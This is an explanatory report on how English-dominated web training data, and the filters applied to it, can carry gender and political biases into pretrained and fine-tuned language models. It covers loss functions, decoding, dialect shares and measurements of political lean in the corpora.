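# English-centric web pretraining data and the transfer of political and gender bias into fine-tuned language models

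## How does a language model pick up a bias from its training text?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Developers train these programs on very large collections of text, mostly English and mostly from the web, and then adapt them to uses such as answering questions, screening job applications or moderating comments. Web text reflects the opinions and habits of the people who wrote it. If those people lean to one side in politics, or write about surgeons mainly as men, a model can learn these biases along with the grammar, and the adapted version may still show them. Researchers call this persistence *bias transfer*, and they disagree about how often it happens.

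### The stages of training

A language model does most of its learning in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a corpus of billions of words, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the right word more probable next time. The result is a *base model*, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. For example, the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity.

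*Fine-tuning* means further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. *Instruction tuning* is a form of fine-tuning that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable answers to train the model to respond to requests. Developers often follow it with preference alignment, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers and training raises the probability of the chosen one. *Prompting* does not change the model's parameters. The user or developer puts an instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, before the text that the model has to continue. *Adaptation* means any of these ways of fitting a pretrained model to a use.

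Research on bias often involves two families of model. A *causal model*, such as GPT or Llama, predicts each word from the words before it and so can generate text. A *masked model*, such as BERT or RoBERTa, fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Masked models don't write text, and developers usually fine-tune them as classifiers, which read a text and output a label such as "toxic" or "surgeon". The difference matters because much of the older evidence on bias transfer concerns masked models, while the chat systems most people use are causal.

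### From word counts to probabilities

At no point in pretraining does anyone tell the model what surgeons are like. The only signal is the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability close to zero gives a very large loss. The average over a text is the cross-entropy loss, which Jurafsky and Martin write as

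$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{1},\dots,w_{t})$$

where each *w* is a token (a word or a piece of a word), *T* is the number of predictions, and *p* is the model's probability for the next token given everything before it.

*Perplexity* is the same quantity on a friendlier scale. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to a whole text of *n* tokens, with a correction for length:

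$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_{1},\dots,w_{n}) = P(w_{1},\dots,w_{n})^{-1/n} = e^{L}$$

The last step holds when the loss uses the natural logarithm. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, and a perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between two equally likely tokens. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so their perplexities are hard to compare unless they use the same tokeniser, the program that does the splitting.

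Which probabilities make the loss as low as it can go? Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives the exact answer for a model that could represent any function of its input. The best possible prediction is the frequency in the corpus:

$$p(\text{next token}\mid\text{context}) = \frac{\text{number of times the context and that token occur together}}{\text{number of times the context occurs}}$$

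*Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting model errors, makes the same point in terms of distance. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the gap between the data's probability distribution and the model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

An invented example shows what this does to a skewed corpus. Suppose 1,000 sentences begin "The surgeon said that", and 700 of them continue with "he" and 300 with "she". Let *q* be the model's probability for "he" and 1 − *q* its probability for "she". The average loss on that word is

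$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.7. At that point the loss is 0.611 and the perplexity 1.84. A model that gave the two pronouns equal probability would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2. One that overshot, with 0.9 for "he", would do worse still, at 0.765 and 2.15. Training therefore pushes towards 0.7 from both sides. An even-handed model is a worse predictor of this corpus than a skewed one, and as long as next-token loss is the only goal, every further pass over the 1,000 sentences pulls an even-handed model back towards the skew.

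Izzo points out that a string of twenty or more tokens is unlikely to occur more than once even in a huge corpus, so for most contexts the model has no useful frequency to copy and must generalise from similar contexts. Pretraining makes this possible, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, by giving similar internal representations to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "hard" and "difficult". A skew around one word can therefore spread to words with similar representations. For example, a model could give "he" a high probability after a rare surgical job title that the corpus never pairs with a pronoun.

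Training pushes a model toward the frequencies in its corpus, but real models only partly reach them. Izzo compared the Pythia models, a family of open research models of up to 12 billion parameters, with counts from their own training text. The match was almost perfect on 20% of a sample chosen to cover short and long, rare and common contexts. In the surgeon example, a match that close would put the probability of "he" between about 0.694 and 0.706. Agreement generally grew with model size and training compute. But model and corpus differed considerably on a long tail of contexts, and the match was particularly poor for frequent contexts with many plausible continuations. Counting pronouns in a corpus therefore gives a reasonable first guess about a model's probabilities, but checking that guess requires measuring the model.

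### From probabilities to output

A language model assigns a probability to "he" and to "she", such as 0.7 for one of them, and a decoding rule then picks the word that readers see. This rule can make the gap between how often the two words appear larger than the gap between their probabilities.

The simplest rule, *greedy decoding*, always takes the likeliest token. In the example it produces "he" 1,000 times out of 1,000, and the women who made up 30% of the corpus disappear. Developers seldom use greedy decoding for open-ended text, because the results are repetitive. They usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, after adjusting those probabilities with a setting called *temperature*, written τ. The model's raw scores go through a division by τ before they become probabilities, which has the effect of raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that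 the total is 1. At a temperature of 0.5 each probability is squared:

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

| Rule for choosing the word | Share of "he" | "She" per 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 60% | 396 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 (the model's own probabilities) | 70% | 300 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 84% | 155 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.1 | over 99.9% | fewer than 1 |
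| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 |

Low temperatures are common because they cut out improbable words, but the same calculation unintentionally makes any minority continuation rarer, such as a female surgeon or a minority political opinion. A classifier that reports only its top label works like greedy decoding, so a modest difference in its internal scores for two groups can become a yes for one and a no for the other.

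Context limits how much this bias affects the model's predictions. If an earlier sentence has introduced the surgeon as Maria, the relevant frequencies are those of words that follow a woman's name, and "she" becomes much more likely than "he". The bias has the most effect when the text doesn't indicate the person's gender.

### What counts as a bias

So far "skew" has meant only a departure from an even split. Calling it a bias requires saying what the model should do instead. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet et al., 2022) defines bias as a systematic deviation in behaviour from a norm. For occupations, the norm is that a model should associate a word like "nurse" or "carpenter" equally strongly with either gender. The paper treats harm as a separate question that depends on the application. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda et al., 2022) includes harm in the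 definition, describing a bias as a statistical association that leads to harm for historically marginalised social groups. That definition suits gender better than politics, since a model's output can put a political party at a disadvantage without the party being a marginalised group.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) defines a *stereotype* as a generalised and unjustified belief about a social group. Researchers most often test gender stereotypes about occupations, such as the belief that surgeons are men and nurses are women.

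For politics, the basic notion is *political stance*, a consistent tendency to support or oppose a policy, in a document or in a model's answers. A single answer in favour of a higher minimum wage isn't enough to establish a stance, because it may reflect only the phrasing of the question. Researchers can also look for political skew without asking the model for an opinion. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, propose that a politically fair model should have equal perplexity on the texts of all parties. This ties political bias directly to the training loss, and it works on base models, which respond erratically to questionnaires. However, one party's speeches may be easier to predict because they are more formulaic, or because they are longer and later words have more context behind them. Lerner and Yvon had to match the parties' texts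 for length before comparing them. Equal perplexity also doesn't show whether a model would argue for or against a party's policies.

Researchers also classify biases by where they measure them. *Intrinsic bias* is a skewed association in the pretrained model itself, before it is adapted to a task. Researchers often measure it by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" in a sentence such as "___ is a surgeon". *Extrinsic bias* is a difference in how an adapted model treats groups when it performs a task. Steed and colleagues use the example of a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their online biographies. In a hypothetical case where it recognises 80 of 100 male surgeons and only 60 of 100 female surgeons, the ratio of the female rate to the male rate is 0.75. This ratio measures extrinsic bias, and researchers can compute it without looking inside the model.

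Representational harms are demeaning or stereotyped descriptions of a group, as when a translation system makes every doctor male and every nurse female. Allocational harms occur when a system distributes something of value unequally. If an employer used the biography classifier to find candidates, the women it failed to recognise as surgeons could get fewer calls from recruiters. Researchers usually treat intrinsic bias as a sign of representational harm. It doesn't by itself establish allocational harm, because a model's preference for one pronoun in a test sentence doesn't show how a hiring tool built on that model will rank candidates.

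### Is a model biased if it mirrors the real world?

In many countries, most surgeons are men. One could argue that a model that gives "he" the higher probability for a surgeon has learned a fact, and that correcting this would make the model less accurate.

The disagreement is older than current language models, and Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace it to unstated assumptions. They distinguish the *construct space*, which holds the qualities a decision ought to depend on, from the *observed space*, which holds what can actually be measured. For example, a college may want to select for potential but have only test scores. Under the worldview they call "what you see is what you get", the measurements reflect the qualities accurately, so a system may act on differences between groups in the data. Under "we're all equal", the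 groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, so any difference in the data must come from the way society produced or recorded it. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) illustrates the problem with a prediction of reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the arrest records will show a gap even where the two groups reoffend equally often. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether the groups really differ, because the true rate of reoffending is typically impossible to measure and has to be assumed.

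Sivakumar and colleagues apply the "we're all equal" worldview to language models. When a model's associations follow the gender make-up of occupations in US labour statistics, they treat the skew as a structural bias that should be corrected. Someone who holds the other worldview would consider the same associations accurate.

Two facts narrow the dispute. First, a corpus records how often people write about male and female surgeons, which depends on who is famous, who is in the news and who is writing, so a model that matches the corpus exactly may still misstate the workforce. Second, a decoding rule turns even perfectly matched probabilities into 84% or 100% "he", which is inaccurate under either worldview. The remaining dispute is over the use of a true group average. The average may be a reasonable guess about an unnamed surgeon in a story, but it is a poor reason to doubt that a particular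 woman is a surgeon when her biography describes ten years of operations.

### The bias transfer hypothesis and its links

Steed and colleagues named the central claim the *bias transfer hypothesis*, which holds that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pretrained model carry over to the tasks it performs after fine-tuning, where they can cause further harm. They also describe a weaker version, in which the pretrained model at least mostly determines the harms that appear later. Sivakumar and colleagues extended the claim from fine-tuning to prompting. If the hypothesis is true, cleaning up one base model would improve every product built on it, but if it is false, that work would do little for those products, and developers should look at their own fine-tuning data. Tests on fine-tuned classifiers and on prompted models have given conflicting results.

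The full path from English web text to a biased product has three links, and each needs its own evidence.

The training loss gives a strong reason to expect a pretrained model to pick up biases from its text, but this reasoning relies on an idealised model rather than on measurements. Showing that a corpus and a model lean the same way is fairly easy. Changing the text, retraining, and checking whether the model changes too provides more convincing evidence.

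*From pretrained model to adapted model.* Adaptation can weaken a pretrained bias or leave it in place, depending on the method and the data. Instruction tuning, like much other fine-tuning of causal models, uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but on new data. If the new data contain many surgeons, half of them women, the loss pulls the 0.7 towards 0.5. If they contain no surgeons, little acts on the old association directly, and it may survive unchanged. Preference alignment instead favours the answers that raters prefer, however often those answers appear in any corpus. Prompting changes no parameters, so the pretrained associations remain and only the context can counteract them. Sivakumar and colleagues note that most studies, including theirs, establish only a correlation between bias before adaptation and bias after it, although the word "transfer" suggests a cause. Such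 a correlation can have a common source. Wikipedia and a fine-tuning set of online biographies are products of the same culture, so a classifier could learn from the biographies alone the same stereotype that the base model had learned from Wikipedia.

An *English-centric* model is trained on far more English than any other language. It may use many of the same parameters to answer in Portuguese or Turkish, so associations it learned from English can affect those answers. But a bias in its Portuguese answers could equally come from the Portuguese training text, whose writers have their own stereotypes and party loyalties. Finding the same bias in both languages is consistent with either explanation. To distinguish them, a researcher has to change what the model learns in English, keep the Portuguese text the same, and then test the model in Portuguese.

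## How much of the training text is English, and who wrote it?

English makes up a little under half of the pages in the largest public web archive, but about 90% of the text in several documented training mixes. Developers create most of that difference by filtering and weighting the raw web data. The filters also affect which English-speaking writers remain in the corpus.

### From the web to the training mix

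Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of over 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. English usually makes up nearly half of a month's crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts English at 42.1%, and compares each language's share of the crawl with its share of the world's speakers and its share of the data on Hugging Face, a website where developers post datasets and models.

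| Language | Speakers | Common Crawl pages | Hugging Face data by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

Another 30% of the Hugging Face volume consists of multilingual datasets that include English. English-only datasets account for 79% of all downloads to date but only 68% of those in November 2025, so developers may be starting to use more multilingual data.

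Estimates of how much of the web itself is English depend on who crawls it and what they count. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites, rather than pages, for August 2026. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, so a count that allows one language per site misses much of the non-English text. In *ClueWeb22* (2022), a collection based on a commercial search engine, English made up less than 50% of the most visited pages and less than 40% of the largest version. Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues note in *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) that Common Crawl isn't a representative sample of the web.

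All of these figures are far below the English share of the training mixes. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) lists that share for three models released between 2020 and 2023: about 93% for GPT-3, 90% for Llama 2 and nearly 90% for Claude 2. If all pages were equally long, a developer starting from a crawl that was 42% English would have to keep English pages at about 12 times the rate of other pages to reach 90%.

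The most direct way to restrict a corpus to English is a language filter, a small program that estimates the probability that a page is in English. Developers drop pages that score below a threshold. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds for several corpora. C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that many developers have used, required a score of 0.99, while the first Llama model required 0.5. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that a language identifier classified between 95.9% and 100% of the documents in nine such corpora as English. Because the builders had selected for English, this result mainly shows that the filters worked.

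Two other choices by developers also favor English text. Developers often score pages by how closely they resemble reference texts such as English Wikipedia, so even a well-written page in Portuguese would tend to score poorly. They also repeat sources they consider good. The Pile, a widely used research corpus, includes Wikipedia three times.

Few developers now publish the language shares of their training data, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates them for open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). It has each model generate 100,000 random sequences and counts the languages. This assumes that a model's output mirrors its training corpus, which is only partly true. The estimates were strongly English for all the widely used models in the comparison. The paper checked its method using a rank correlation with Llama 2's published shares,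 which tests the order of the languages but not the accuracy of the percentages.

### Deliberately multilingual corpora

Some recent mixes are much less English. The research models in *TokEval* (2026), a project for evaluating tokenisers, trained on 36.9% English web text, 33.4% text in 30 other languages, 16% mathematics and 13.6% code. English made up about half of the general web text. The code adds some English, because programmers write most of their comments in English.

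The other half was divided very unevenly among languages, though. Russian made up 18% of the mix and Tamil 0.1%. These are shares of bytes, which overstate the amount of Russian because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and an English letter takes one. By number of documents, Russian was closer to 11%.

Older multilingual corpora have even larger gaps. mC4, the multilingual version of C4, covers 101 languages, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, or 4.5 million English tokens for every Javanese one.

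For small languages, it is also unclear whether the text reflects how people ordinarily write. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from websites devoted to the Bible or from Wikipedia and related sites. A model trained only on FineWeb2's text in one of these languages could therefore learn many of its associations with women and men from the Bible.

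### Where the English pages come from

A language label doesn't show where a page's author lives, so researchers have often used the server's location instead. Elazar and colleagues looked up 100,000 random web addresses from each of five English corpora and found that most of the pages were hosted in the United States, and most of the rest in other English-speaking countries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an earlier audit of C4, found that 51.3% of pages were hosted in the United States. It estimated that India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States, yet India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%.

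Both papers acknowledge that a server's location is weak evidence of where an author lives. A blogger in Lagos who rents space in a Virginia data centre counts as American. Large sites also keep copies of their pages in several countries, and a lookup may find a copy instead of the original. These errors probably exaggerate the American share, although nobody has measured by how much.

Sorting pages by the country code at the end of their web address gives almost the opposite picture. In *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, Dunn and Adams (2020) assigned pages to countries by endings such as .ca for Canada and left out .com, which has no country. North America then supplied only 1.4% of the words, against 27.4% for Eastern Europe, and the English share fell to 30%. This happens because Americans rarely use their own country code. Common Crawl reports that 55% of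 the addresses in a 2025 crawl had generic endings such as .com, so this method discards over half the archive. The amount of text per country also matched real populations only loosely, with a correlation of 0.49 even after Dunn and Adams adjusted for internet access.

Site owners' descriptions of themselves are better evidence. Lucy and colleagues searched "about" pages for place names and could link 63% of 10.3 million English-language websites to a country. They checked 200 pages by hand and found that about 79% of the sites with an identified country were based in the country the page mentioned most often. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for the majority of the sites, and India came third. The United States still leads by this measure, but Indian writers are more visible than in the server counts.

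### American and British English

Nayeem and Rafiei avoid the question of location and measure the dialect of the text itself. They compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms, some that differ in spelling (such as *color* and *colour*) and some in vocabulary (such as *apartment* and *flat*). For each pair they computed the American share in a corpus:

$$P_{\text{American}} = \frac{f_{\text{American}}}{f_{\text{American}} + f_{\text{British}}}$$

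where *f* is the number of times each form occurs.

A word list misses differences in grammar and phrasing, so they also built a score called DiAlign. It takes every run of two to five words in a text and looks up how common the phrase is in American and in British books. Each phrase then counts towards one dialect with the weight

$$\left|\log_2\frac{f_{\text{American}}}{f_{\text{British}}}\right| \times \frac{|f_{\text{American}}-f_{\text{British}}|}{f_{\text{American}}+f_{\text{British}}}$$

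and phrases that contain a form from the word list get an extra boost. Before that boost, a phrase twice as common in American books adds 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 to the American total, and one eight times as common adds 3 × 7/9 = 2.33. A few strongly regional phrases can therefore outweigh many mild ones. On 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC, DiAlign picked the right dialect 93% of the time.

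American forms were ahead on every measure in all six pretraining corpora:

| Corpus | Spelling, % American | Vocabulary, % American | DiAlign, % American |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 86.8 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Wikipedia | 72.9 | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| C4 (web) | 75.1 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| RefinedWeb (web) | 77.3 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| RedPajama (mixed, sample) | 76.0 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| Dolma (mixed, sample) | 77.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 |

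Fine-tuning on public datasets adds more text with much the same skew toward American English. Nayeem and Rafiei counted 28.9 million occurrences of their word pairs in 21 public datasets for instruction tuning and preference alignment, and 76% were American. The share ranged from 65% in Databricks Dolly to 90% in one of the WizardLM sets, and was 81% across the preference and safety data.

They then looked for the skew in the models' tokenisers, which split rare words into more pieces than common ones. In all nine tokenisers, British vocabulary needed 13% to 19% more tokens than the American equivalents. The gap for spelling was only 3% to 5%, and one Italian tokeniser showed no significant difference. Although StableLM-2 comes from a British company, it splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4 does because it inherited an American vocabulary.

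Nayeem and Rafiei next measured the training loss on individual sentences. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and kept those with equal numbers of tokens. They tested the base and post-trained versions of five model families, and all ten models had a higher average loss on the British version. In every family, the gap was larger after post-training.

That last result matters for bias transfer because the skew from pretraining is larger in the adapted model. The mostly American post-training data could explain the increase, but a post-trained model differs from its base in many other ways, and nobody has repeated the training with a balanced mix of dialects. It is also doubtful that gender bias behaves the same way, because developers often try to reduce it during post-training, while few are likely to be concerned about American versus British spelling.

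Finally, ten models wrote 50-word answers to questions from two public datasets. When the models were asked simply for English, DiAlign classed 66% to 79% of each model's answers as American. When they were asked for British English, this fell to 30% to 51% for seven models but was still 63% to 70% for the three smallest. Prompting can therefore greatly weaken a pretrained default without removing it, at least for dialect.

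The study compares the 75% American share with an even split between American and British forms, which isn't an obvious norm. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so a fair share based on those two populations would be mostly American. But schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia mostly follow British conventions, and including their readers and writers would move the fair share back towards British forms. The finding that American English dominates is solid, but whether it is over-represented depends on which populations one counts.

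Dialect is also imperfect evidence of who wrote a page. A Kenyan author may accept a spellchecker's American corrections, and a growing amount of web text has no human author. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how much of Common Crawl's text in different languages is AI-written or AI-edited. Its estimates are less certain outside English because detectors perform unevenly there. Models write American English by default, so some of the American spelling in newer crawls may come from them.

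Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that the dominant sources may also carry cultural conventions and perspectives. That is plausible, but they measured words rather than opinions, and American writers with different politics can share the same spellings, such as *color*.

### Whose pages the filters remove

Raw web text is full of boilerplate, pornography and hate speech, so after language filtering, developers usually apply a *quality filter*, which scores pages and removes some or all of the low-scoring ones. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish reference texts (Wikipedia, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and books) from random Common Crawl pages. The filter was more likely to keep pages that resembled the reference texts.

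Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, using each school's postcode to match it with census data. The filter gave higher scores to schools in richer, more urban and better educated places. Each effect was small on its own. For example, a doubling of local house prices went with a rise of one percentage point. By the study's coefficients, a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have a degree would score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 15% do and houses cost a quarter as much. All these factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

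Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got similar scores, so the filter did not select for accuracy. Writing from schools in Democratic-leaning counties scored higher, but those counties also tend to be urban and educated, so this doesn't show that the filter selects for liberal writing.

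Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters, six for quality and four for identifying English, on a much wider range of writers. They took 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from 24 Common Crawl snapshots and paired each "about" page with another page from the same site. They used the self-description to work out the site's topic, its country and the owner's social roles, such as "teacher" or "mother". They compared the filters under two cutoffs, one that removed roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and one that kept only the top 10%. A filter whose scores were unrelated to social role would remove about 10% of every group under the first cutoff and keep about 10% under the second.

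| Filter | Hardest-hit role when the bottom 10% go | Best-preserved role when only the top 10% stay |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (GPT-3 style) | home inspectors, 33% removed | correspondents, 38% kept |
| Resembles Reddit links | home inspectors, 31% removed | game developers, 43% kept |
| Resembles pages that Wikipedia cites | quilters, 25% removed | correspondents, 32% kept |
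| Resembles Wikipedia | wedding planners, 21% removed | laureates, 35% kept |
| English according to fastText | lighting designers, 19% removed | Christians, 32% kept |

The pages a filter selects mostly reflect its reference texts. A filter built on Reddit links tends to select pages related to software, and one built on Wikipedia tends to select pages related to opera singers and composers. Filters based on simple rules, such as minimum length and limits on repetition, also had uneven effects. One set removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Many of the removed pages were product lists with little continuous text.

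Some of the hardest-hit groups, such as quilters, wedding planners and owners who call themselves "momma", are probably mostly women. But Lucy and colleagues chose not to measure gender, and two of the English identifiers gave unusually high scores to owners who call themselves "mummy". The study shows that filters change the mix of occupations and topics, which could change how often women appear in the text, but it doesn't establish an overall effect on women's writing.

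Geography mattered most for the language filters. CLD2, one of the English identifiers, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Asian sites still got lower scores after the researchers controlled for topic and page length. Some pages mixed English with another language, and on others the program misclassified local names as foreign text. A Taipei shopkeeper's English page may therefore be left out of an English corpus if it includes a Chinese translation. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores.

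These experiments tested one filter at a time, but developers apply several in sequence and rarely publish the details. The combined effect on a current commercial model is unknown.

### The people behind the reference texts

Developers have used Wikipedia and Reddit both as training text and as the standard for judging other pages, which has given the two sites more influence than their size alone would. Gururangan and colleagues review research finding that men have consistently outnumbered women among Wikipedia's editors, and that fewer editors come from rural areas than from cities. English Wikipedia's content has a similar slant. Of the ten people it mentions most, seven are US presidents, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

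Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 survey figures showing that 71% of Reddit users were men, 59% were between 18 and 29, 43% called themselves liberal and 19% called themselves conservative. The figures are a decade old, but they come from roughly the period when OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI took that text from pages whose links had received at least three upvotes on Reddit.

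However, Reddit's users chose the pages but mostly didn't write them. In an open copy of that corpus, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the two largest sources were the BBC and the *Guardian*, with 1.5% each. The politics of Reddit's users are therefore only indirect evidence about the politics of the text.

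## Which way do training corpora lean politically, and do models follow?

In the English training corpora measured so far, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by roughly two to one, and models trained on them mostly give left-leaning answers. This correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the answers. The strongest evidence of causation comes from research on Chinese state media, in which researchers changed a model's training data and measured the result.

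### Counting left and right

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three families of open models whose training data do not overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew 500,000 random documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and up to 200,000 from most of the other datasets, excluding code and mathematics collections. Removing non-English text left 145,000 to 474,000 documents per dataset.

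Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax", for example), the positions a text takes, and the sides of an issue it leaves out. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the final label was the other model's. If one labelled it left and the other right, the final label was Gemma's. The neutral label covers both non-political text, such as recipes, and centrist opinion.

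| Training data | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
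| DPO data | OLMo 3, preference alignment | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Of every thousand documents in Dolma 3, about 940 have no political lean, 38 lean left and 22 lean right.

The two post-training sets are more lopsided but contain less political content. The right-leaning part of the instruction-tuning sample had only 523 documents. Stereotypes and inclusive language are among the most frequent political topics in these sets, so some of the imbalance may come from examples meant to stop a model from insulting people.

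Filtering doesn't seem to produce the lean. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the four pretraining corpora, have the highest ratios. But the corpora also have different sources, so the comparison can't show that filtering reduces the lean.

### How far to trust the counts

The classifier misses a larger share of left-leaning text than of right-leaning text. On US news articles labelled by human experts, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a small set of web documents, the figures were 89% and 81%. If the news figures held across Dolma 3, correcting for them would raise its left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25.

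False alarms are harder to correct for. The classifier gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. Its false-alarm rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, since the classifier flagged only about 5% of all documents, but the real rate is unknown because the web test set contained no neutral documents. Neutral pages are so common that even a 2% rate would account for about a third of the flagged documents. If the false alarms fell evenly on both sides, they would make the corpora look more balanced than they are, but if neutral articles about, say, climate science tended to get a "left" label, the corpora would look less balanced.

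As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular US news outlets, which they classed as left- or right-leaning using the experts' article labels. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of these documents in RefinedWeb, 85% in Dolma 3 and 80% in Dolmino 3. This support is weaker than it looks because 74 of the 94 outlets were classed as left-leaning, so a corpus with the same number of articles from every outlet would already get 79% of them from left-leaning outlets. They call the check classifier-free, but it only counted documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

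The prompt defines its labels in American terms, with left as a bias towards Democratic or progressive views and right as a bias towards Republican or conservative ones. Yet Narendra Modi's government in India is one of the 20 most frequent topics among both the left- and right-leaning documents in RefinedWeb and the Pile, and it isn't obvious what a Republican position on an Indian state election would be. A British Conservative's defence of public healthcare could also count as left-leaning under these definitions.

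This is unlikely to reverse the direction of the result, which is the same in all six datasets, but it does make the exact ratios doubtful. Ceron and colleagues argue that true neutrality is impossible and that giving every opinion equal room could mean including defences of Nazism, so they don't treat a 1:1 ratio as the right answer. They ask developers for documentation that lets outsiders trace a model's behaviour to its data.

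### From documents to stances

A label of "left" says little about any particular policy, so Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight policy issues. A third language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. The stance score for a corpus is

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones. A score of 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. The counts for RefinedWeb give these scores:

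| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance score | Side that usually supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 | left |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 | left |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | +0.36 | left |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 | left |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | right |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | right |
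| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | right |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | right |

RefinedWeb leans left on all eight issues, but very unevenly. Its documents on migration are almost evenly split, while those on the environment favour protection by nearly four to one. The score ignores volume, so 8 documents against 2 would count the same as 8,000 against 2,000. The classifier's mistakes also affect the score. On 200 hand-labelled documents, the precision of the classifier, GPT-5.4 mini, (the share of its labels that were correct) ranged from 69% for law and order to 86% for migration.

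The researchers tested the models on 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for a larger welfare state. The researchers used six wordings of each statement, including a negated one and one with the meaning reversed, and paired each wording with 12 instructions. They sampled 30 answers for every combination, or 2,160 per statement, and averaged them into a score between −1 and 1.

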